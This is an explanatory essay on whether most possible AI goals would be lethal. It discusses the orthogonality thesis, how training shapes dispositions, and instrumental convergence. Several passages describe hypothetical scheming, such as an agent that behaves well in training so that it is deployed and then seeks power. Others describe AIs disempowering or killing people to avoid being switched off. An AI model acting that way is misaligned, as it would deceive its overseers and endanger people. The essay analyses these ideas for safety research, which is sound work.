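# The space of possible minds and the argument that most AI goals would be lethal

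## Goals, training and probability

One classic argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe is based on the range of goals an AI might have. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an online essay, summarizes the argument. It holds that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, will have a goal from a vast space of possible goals, and that only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival, so a goal picked at random is almost surely lethal. Critics reply that developers train AI systems rather than picking their goals at random. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training is nothing like drawing evenly from all the possibilities.

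### What a goal is

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives deliberately odd examples of final goals. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the decimal places of pi for ever. The sand-counting AI may also want a boat and electricity, but only because they help it count, so it would stop wanting the boat if a satellite did the job better.

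Goals are easier to compare when written as functions. Call a complete way that things could go, from beginning to end, a possible world. A goal is then a function $U$ that gives every possible world $w$ a score $U(w)$, with higher scores for the worlds the agent prefers. For the sand-counter, $U(w)$ could simply be the number of grains it counts in $w$. An idealised agent takes the action $a$ with the highest expected score,

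$$\sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w),$$

which is the average of the scores, weighted by how likely each world is if the agent does $a$. Suppose the boat trip has an even chance of yielding a count of a billion grains and otherwise yields nothing, while the satellite yields 300 million for certain. The expected scores are 500 million and 300 million, so the agent takes the boat. Two worlds that differ only in the colour of the boat get the same score, and this is what it means for a goal to give something no weight.

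Actual AI systems may be much less tidy. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the looser notion of a "motivation", a pattern of computation that pushes the system toward actions it expects to bring about some result X. X can be as grand as a world full of paperclips or as small as a closing bracket after every opening bracket in a piece of code. They also point out that any behaviour fits some scoring function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. A function's fit to past behaviour is therefore not very informative unless the function also predicts what the system will do in untested situations.

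Researchers also disagree about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope describe "goal realism" as the view that a goal is something in the system that precedes its behaviour and explains it. They favour "goal reductionism", the view that the behaviour comes first and talk of goals is a way of sorting it into patterns. The scoring function is compatible with both views, because it can be read as a description of something inside the machine or as a summary of what the machine does.

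### How a system gets its dispositions

A chatbot is essentially a neural network, a very long formula that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The formula contains a huge number of parameters (or weights), which are quantities that training adjusts. They start with random values, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and at that stage the output is gibberish.

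Developers measure how bad an output is with a number called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss is $-\ln p$, the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

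The training program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Together these slopes form the gradient. The program moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction and repeats the procedure on fresh examples. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step,

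$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

This is gradient descent. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes it *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text. Most of that text comes from people, though no longer all of it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the training data included material that other models had written, alongside text from the public internet and datasets of both public and private origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filters that developers use to remove duplicates and reduce harmful content. The resulting base model is good at continuing almost any kind of text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

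Further training, or post-training, changes that. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in steps. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Post-training can matter more than size. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained this way, to those of much larger base models.

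Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used only tasks with an unambiguous automatic check, because they did not want a reward model's errors to swamp the training signal.

Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a robot to explain how reward changes a network. The robot has a circuit that makes it grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns a high reward, the training update strengthens the parts of the network that led to the grabbing, and the circuit gains influence over what the robot does. The circuit loses influence if the reward is low.

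Developers also choose among the results. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes how its developers saved 16 versions of the model, one every 100 steps of post-training, and tried many ways of merging them. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training before making a final judgement about the dangers of the release candidate. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that outside testers examine different iterations, some with training for harmlessness and some without, and that their findings inform the decision to launch. If a model tests badly, its developers may train it further or decide not to release it.

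Programmers do not type in a final goal at any point in this process. Anthropic has a written description of the values it wants, called Claude's constitution, and aims its post-training at producing an assistant that behaves accordingly. But developers adjust billions of parameters through examples and scores, and the result is a set of dispositions, or tendencies to do certain things in certain circumstances. A "training outcome" is the network produced by a particular architecture, dataset, algorithm and round of selection by developers.

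### Possible and probable

Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces one time in ten. Five of the six possible outcomes are numbers below six, but the chance of rolling one of them is only one half. A list of possible outcomes is therefore not enough to determine how likely each one is.

A statement about "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone says which measure it uses. A measure is a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possibilities, so that the weights of two sets with nothing in common add up to the weight of both together. If the total weight is 1, the measure is a probability distribution. For a die, one can count faces, which gives each face the same weight. Counting breaks down when there are infinitely many possibilities. Every whole number can be paired with its own multiple of ten (1 with 10, 2 with 20 and so on), so counting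 does not make the multiples of ten a minority. The same problem applies to goals, because there are infinitely many scoring functions.

Length is a natural measure for a continuous range, such as the points on a ruler between 0 and 1. The stretch from 0 to 0.3 has weight 0.3, and any single point has weight zero, even though a dart thrown at the ruler must hit some point. When mathematicians say that "almost all" points have a property, they usually mean that the exceptions have total weight zero. Whether they do depends on the measure. If a dart-thrower hits the exact midpoint half the time, the measure that describes those throws gives the midpoint a weight of 0.5.

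A measure on one set of things also fixes a measure on whatever depends on them. If the one and the six of the loaded die are painted red and the other faces white, red has a chance of 0.6 and white 0.4. Similarly, a neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and many settings of them produce the same behaviour, so choosing the parameters at random also fixes a distribution over behaviours. This distribution is very uneven. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which the probabilities of different input-output functions vary by orders of magnitude.

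Two more terms are needed. A prior is the probability distribution one starts from, before taking some piece of evidence into account. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose somebody rolls the loaded die out of sight and truthfully reports that the number is even. The remaining possibilities are two, four and six, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of a six therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. With a fair die, the same report would raise it from one sixth to only one third, because the priors are different. Anyone who can roll the die a few hundred times beforehand can estimate the prior from the results. Without any rolls, a person might use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour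 any of them.

### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

Training data never settle everything. Take three data points at which the output equals the input: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. The rule $y = x$ fits them perfectly. So does

$$y = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for any number $c$ at all, because the extra term vanishes at all three points. For an input of 4 the first rule gives 4, while the second gives $4 + 6c$, which can be anything. A learning method has to return some rule or other, and its tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data and not others is its inductive bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, this bias is implicit: nobody designed the algorithm to have it, and researchers have to discover what it is. One form is simplicity bias, which *A Modern Look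 at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes as a tendency to prefer simple functions that is present even before training starts.

On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss why an AI might end up with aims that its developers never trained into it. They imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth and regular movements of its arm, approving looks from the barn's owner, or some mixture of these. An AI with any of these goals would paint the barn, but its goal would affect what it did if, for example, the owner went away or somebody offered it a brighter colour.

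Mallen and Shlegeris consider a case closer to current practice, in which a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model. One version of the agent wants the reward itself. Another wants many paperclips in the distant future and writes good code so that its developers will deploy it. This is an example of scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. A third has no overall aim, only a patchwork of habits that earns full marks. In their simplified model, all three do as well as possible in training. After deployment, the second would probably seek long-term power, while the third's behavior would depend on which habits it had.

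It would help to be able to identify a network's goals by examining its internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a small experiment in which researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier failed. The researchers conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it cannot be recognised from their parameters, though they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. The networks were also tiny, linear and trained on artificial data, so it is unclear how much the result applies to large language models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) is more hopeful about language models and proposes three signs of a goal to look for in a model's internal computations: an intention forms before the action begins, the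 same internal state guides the action in different environments, and this state lasts while the action is under way.

One can often guess what an animal is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover much of what a dog does. There is no comparable list for language models, and it is contested whether they have drives at all. The paper adds that different attributions of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

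Where the candidates do differ in ways that matter, conditional probability shows what good behaviour in training can and cannot establish. The report that the die showed an even number ruled out three faces, but it left the six five times as likely as the two, just as before. In the same way, if two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ would make exactly the same training behaviour $D$ equally likely, then

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}.$$

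Observing $D$ is evidence against goals that would have led to something else, but it doesn't change the odds between $g_1$ and $g_2$. Those odds have to come from the inductive bias of the training method, from what pretraining had already put into the network, or from tests in situations where the two goals would lead to different actions.

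## What the size of the space of possible minds shows

The argument that most AI goals would be lethal starts with a picture of all the minds that could exist, before any training takes place. That picture is older than the argument. "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, urged people to stop sorting the world into things with minds and things without them. Children, chimpanzees, mice and computers running different programs differ in many ways at once, so Sloman described a space with "many discontinuities" that is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy (quoted in Ball 2022, *The Book of Minds*). He proposed to explore it by listing what different systems can do, such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then asking what gives them those abilities. Classifying minds in this way does not require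 measuring how much of the space each kind takes up.

### Yudkowsky's map

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) put the idea to a different use when he tried to explain why people are so bad at imagining minds unlike their own. Part of his answer comes from genetics. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. Then only $(1/2)^{10}$ of the population, or one individual in 1,024, has all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour any of the genes until the others are common. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species therefore ends up nearly universal, and individuals differ in the details. No such process keeps AI designs alike. Yudkowsky wrote that two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which both have ATP synthase, a molecular machine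 that has barely changed in two billion years.

The best-known version of his map appears in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. A tiny dot represents all humans. Around it lies an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be far cleverer than us but would still be people in a sense we could recognise. A larger volume holds the posthuman minds, which include everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere of possible minds holds those too strange to call even posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection, because it produces wings and eyes without being a mind. The map has no scale, and Yudkowsky did not measure any of its regions.

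Yudkowsky then considered only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A string of a trillion bits can take $2^{10^{12}}$ different values, a number with about 300 billion digits. He argued that any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, while any claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. He concluded that one should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

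People mostly make such claims, he thought, because they imagine what they would do in the machine's place. This habit is hard to break. The 2006 draft describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people read stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Their answers and retellings were still strongly anthropomorphic, though less so than those of people who had read similar stories about God. People can also repeat the mistake after recognising it. Someone may accept that an insect-like alien would not start out attracted to soft human skin, but then add that a sufficiently advanced alien would notice that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

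Yudkowsky was cautioning about a way of reasoning and did not draw a forecast from the number of possible minds. The 2006 draft explains why a forecast about a particular machine might be possible. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program performs multiplication, but engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. They know what their design does regardless of how many other programs were possible.

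### How much the numbers prove

The talk of "chances" makes the designs sound like lottery tickets. Suppose for a moment that they are, and that each design has some property $X$ with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The expected number of designs with $X$ is

$$p \times 2^{10^{12}}.$$

Now let $p$ be tiny, say one divided by a 1 with a billion zeros after it. The expected number of minds with $X$ still has about 300 billion digits, so the space almost certainly contains at least one. But a design picked at random almost certainly lacks $X$, because the size of the space doesn't make such minds any more common.

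The designs are also not really independent. Some universal claims hold no matter how many chances they have to fail, because logic or mathematics guarantees them. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, concedes that the argument from size is "exceptionally generic" and would apply equally to any property of a mind, though it still gives the argument some weight. The argument supports the existence of kind minds just as well as that of cruel or indifferent ones. A companion article, *Mind design space is wide*, points out that one can still ask what properties most designs have, but answering that requires a measure over the designs, which the map does not supply.

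Adding more minds does not help the argument. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software, and therefore as a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number. He proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one whose favourite number is $N$, copying it, changing the copy's favourite number to $N+1$, and repeating the process. One could list all the minds by checking each whole number and keeping those that encode a mind. However, no general test for this exists, so Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on each check. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are then a finite group within an infinite set.

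But the proof also shows that we can learn little about the goals of possible minds from their infinite number. If we start with a mind devoted to human welfare, the recipe produces infinitely many such minds, which differ only in their favourite numbers. It does the same if we start with a mind devoted to paperclips. The two collections can be paired one to one, as the whole numbers can with the multiples of ten, so neither is a majority by count.

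### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses the space of possible minds to make a claim about goals. He begins with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different. Their brains were nearly identical, so they are close together in the space of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

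"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can have plenty of it while wanting something ridiculous. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom similarly argues that the thesis can be true even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

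The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. His counterexamples include goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and unusable goals, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

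He also says that for even this version to be false, there would have to be some goal $G$ that no efficient agent in the real world could have. No training or evolution could then produce such an agent, and a society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, which is hard to believe if $G$ is making paperclips.

Which goals an agent can have may also depend on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a version of the thesis on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment from one on which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the first version. In an example from Bostrom, others can inspect an agent's goals and will make deals only with agents that value keeping their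 word for its own sake. The agent then has a reason to adopt that final goal, whatever it wanted before.

### Cubes for pay and cubes for their own sake

The best argument for the thesis does not depend on the size of the space. In *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would keep going even after realising that cubes are boring, unless something else paid as well. To make cubes well, the person needs to know how many cubes a given policy (a plan for how to act in every situation) would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. These are questions of fact, and their answers are the same whether the person asks them for love, for money or under threat.

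A hypothetical mind could use the same calculations to steer its behaviour directly, adopting the policy with the highest expected number of cubes. It need not be mistaken about ethics. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, once it was smart enough, it could ace a written ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes people would find funny. But those answers and predictions wouldn't determine what it did.

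Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is only that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, because pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, don't count against either form. A cube-maker would refute the strong form if it needed a blind spot to avoid noticing how pointless cubes are, and that blind spot also made it a worse planner.

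The main philosophical challenge here comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. As Dung explains their point in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, humans can step back from their goals and ask whether those goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so it would be strange if a superintelligence could not.

The usual answer is that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a mind a standard for judging it. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and, given his present values, objects to them. A cube-maker considering whether to care for people instead would refuse because it would foresee fewer cubes. This seems right for a mind designed to evaluate everything, including changes to itself, by counting cubes. It leaves open whether a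 mind produced by training would reflect in such an orderly way.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic to treat intelligence and values as independent, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, evolved intelligence has values built in from the start. That may well be true of organisms, but it is evidence about how the intelligence we know of came about, and the thesis covers minds that came about in any way.

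### From possible to probable

People use the phrase "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, which differ in how much they support an argument for catastrophe. The weakest is that for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent mind that has it. A stronger claim is that intelligence does little to constrain goals, so you can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from how intelligent it is. The strongest is the prediction that the AIs people actually build will have arbitrary goals.

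In the notation of probability, with $g$ standing for a goal, the claim about constraint is usually taken to mean

$$P(g \mid \text{high intelligence}) \approx P(g),$$

while the forecast is that $P(g \mid \text{the way the AI was trained})$ is spread thinly over a huge range of goals. The possibility claim involves no probabilities at all. It does not imply the claim about constraint, just as the existence of tall people with small feet does not stop height from being a good guide to shoe size. And the claim about constraint does not imply the forecast. A car's top speed tells you very little about its colour, but a factory that stocks only red paint will turn out red cars.

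Critics accuse writers on AI risk of switching between these claims, defending the modest one when challenged and relying on a bolder one otherwise. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion. Bostrom had in mind a graph with orthogonal axes, where a point can have any pair of coordinates. Many readers who know some statistics will take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim.

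Armstrong's wording shows how easily a claim about which goals are possible can become a claim about which are likely. After arguing that agents with almost any goal can exist, he turns to what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This is a modest claim if it means that intelligence rules out very few goals. But it could also mean that intelligence is hardly any help in predicting which goal an agent has, a far stronger claim that the argument about what can exist doesn't support. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

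Both papers contain the necessary warnings. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans, would be easy in practice. Armstrong notes that real AIs will come from specific teams using specific methods, which will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. He writes that for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. The charge is therefore a fair criticism of some of the papers' phrasing, and applies more strongly to people who cite them as evidence that a dangerous AI is likely.

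Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their 2025 page that the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They do believe that gradient descent favours complex, weird and unintended preferences, but they present this as an argument unrelated to orthogonality, and their pessimism has to rest on it.

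The possibility claim is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, an unspoken assumption that Myers and Everett describe in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the claim similarly, to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. But the lack of a guarantee is compatible with either a 1% or a 99% chance of disaster.

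### The 2026 dispute over selection

A critic can accept that strange minds are possible and still argue that they would not last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online forum post, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but at some point a small disturbance will knock it over. On this view, an AI that spends resources on paperclips would eventually lose out to AIs that spend everything on continuing to exist.

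In April 2026 a writer using the name lumpenspace developed this objection in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist, but denies that such a goal is a plausible endpoint for systems that train, compete and modify themselves. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and as an AI's understanding of physics deepens, the AI has to keep translating the concept into whatever it now takes the world to consist of. A rival that values greater intelligence avoids this work, so lumpenspace expects competition to favour agents that want intelligence for its own sake.

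A small disadvantage can matter a great deal if it recurs. Suppose two kinds of AI multiply in rounds, and devotion to paperclips slows one kind's growth enough that its numbers relative to the other fall by 1% per round. After 1,000 rounds, that ratio is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one 23,000th, of its starting value. This result depends entirely on the disadvantage persisting over many rounds. Lumpenspace argues for the disadvantage by analogy and does not estimate its size. Lumpenspace also acknowledges that a paperclip-maker can study physics and accumulate computing power as means to its end, so the remaining disadvantage might be very small.

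There might also be no rounds, because a single AI could gain a decisive lead and shut down all competition while it still had its original goal. Lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux, and answers that even a lone ruler would need enormous intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and police its own descendants. This answer is weak, because an agent that wants paperclips can use intelligence for all of those tasks, and if it has no rivals, nothing will replace it for having the wrong goal.

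Other critics of the post objected that it did not address the strong thesis, which they read as a claim about how hard it would be for someone who deeply understood intelligence to build a mind with a given goal. They said that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others, and that nobody had denied this. They are right by Arbital's definition of the strong form, since a goal can be easy to build into a mind and still do badly in competition. The selection argument is aimed mainly at the forecast, but it also bears on the version about every environment if a pairing of intelligence and goal counts as impossible wherever it cannot survive.

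Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little comfort, because agents that value intelligence above everything else might have no use for people, and lumpenspace says they need not be friendly. The post also lists observations that would count against the argument, including increasingly capable models that keep to their literal training targets as their picture of the world changes, and self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they happened to inherit.

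## The argument that most goals are lethal

An AI that has no use for people is dangerous only if its goal leads it to act in ways that kill them and it has the power to do so. The classic argument adds these claims to the orthogonality thesis, and then makes a prediction about the goals that real AIs will have:

1. A powerful AI could have any of a vast range of final goals.
2. Most of these goals give no weight to human survival.
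3. A sufficiently powerful agent with such a goal would destroy humanity, either as a side effect of using resources or as a precaution against interference.
4. The AI's goal will be like a random draw from this range, or its developers will aim at a good goal and miss.
5. So a powerful AI will probably cause human extinction.

Different people assert different premises of the argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual support for premise 1. The AI researcher Alexander Turner states premise 2 almost word for word on the website TurnTrout, where he writes that most goals don't include concern for others. Connor Leahy defends premise 3 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a very intelligent system with any goal will, by default, disempower other intelligent beings that are in its way. In another episode of the podcast, Soares gives the missed-aim version of premise 4. He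 argues that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that their developers have very little ability to make them care about good things.

The random-draw version of the argument appears in *IABIED Book Review*, an online essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay compares picking a goal at random to shuffling metal parts in the hope of getting a Boeing 747. The book predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth.

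All five statements assume that the AI will have a goal in the relevant sense. Grace (2022) puts this assumption first in her outline of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The reasons she lists are that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, that training may produce it unintentionally, and that a system with some goal-directedness may become more consistent over time.

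### The argument in use

People rarely set out the argument in full when they talk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks of AI in 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. The study used several language models to extract each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, and then to group the arguments that relied on the same mechanism. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated.

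Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The pessimists' most common mechanism, in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals are not those its developers intended) that pursues goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic reply, in ten chains, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another six chains held that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm, because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. These are objections to the claims that the AI will have the power in premise 3 and a motive to use it, not to the claim that most possible goals give no weight to human survival.

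Koçak and colleagues also traced each disagreement to its root. About two thirds of the roots were disagreements over causes or forecasts, and only 11% were over values. Both sides think extinction would be terrible. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, but the pattern suggests that the dispute is mainly about premises 3 and 4 and how capable AI will become.

### Why indifference might kill

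An AI could harm people without hating them. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system must cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone alive tumours in order to run more trials. The harm here is a side effect. An AI could also kill people as a precaution, because they might switch it off or build a rival. Both possibilities rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as survival and resources.

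Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument works only if agents seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Very few people want that much power, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find ruling the world unappealing.

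Premise 3 is about agents that give people no weight, whereas Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, so his example damages the premise less than it seems to. It does show that an AI with several values, some of them about people, might behave quite differently from one that values only paperclips. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether real AIs will have such values.

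Another objection is that seizing power may not be worthwhile even for an indifferent agent, because specialised work might advance its goal more than a general struggle for control, which has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, answer that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to humans. They add that an agent can use more than one means to an end, just as people need water most urgently but also look after their health in other ways. Developers also have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. Unlike "have fun tonight", "maximise pleasure" has no limits in time or space, and more resources always help to achieve it.

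This answer makes premise 3 most plausible for open-ended goals. A limited goal might be harmless even if it gives people no weight, because the agent needs so little. But it might be lethal if the agent wanted to make absolutely sure nobody interrupted it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the possibility that an advanced AI would have no overall goal, only habits triggered by different situations. They reply that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack, and that a system able to plan would see the value of power. Even habits could include power-seeking if training had selected them for their usefulness. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Some theorems address how many goals favour seeking power, but they are about idealised agents. The step from taking power from people to killing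 them also needs its own justification.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the argument is invalid because it changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. When people claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, they are thinking of general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, in much greater quantity. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end.

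Müller and Cannon argue that using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout won't repair the argument. A Go program with purely instrumental intelligence can be superhuman at the game and endanger nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become a threat, it has to consider things outside the game and realise, say, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with the proceeds of a bank robbery. But a machine that can do this should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first sort of thought and not the second.

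In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a mind can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but intelligence also helps a mind reject falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose the Go machine considers whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no. If it means "reduces pleasure in the world", the answer is yes, but the machine has no more reason to care than the cube-maker did. All the reasoning that makes the machine dangerous, including its reasoning about the world beyond the board, serves its goal. Häggström concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

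This seems right unless there are moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them. Häggström calls this possibility the Moral Realism Tall Order because three things must all be true: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He is sceptical, but he admits that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that an intelligent mind can have a stable goal like making paperclips. Even if the Tall Order held, it would not necessarily save us. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more of it.

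Häggström suggests a middle position, in which minds' goals might drift, as they reflect, towards a limited number of stable endpoints. The vast range of goals in premise 1 would then describe only where AIs start, and we would need to know how many of the endpoints are lethal.

As Müller and Cannon state the argument, its conclusion is only that superintelligence poses an existential risk. Häggström defends that conclusion, and he estimated the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. Someone could therefore accept his whole reply and still reject the claim that extinction is likely.

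### Complex and fragile values

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is complex and fragile. He argues that no short formula captures everything people care about, and that a goal could match nearly all of it and still lead to a worthless future because of one omission.

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives several examples of minds that lack one human value. A mind with every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make genuine discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be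 this serious, not that all of them would be.

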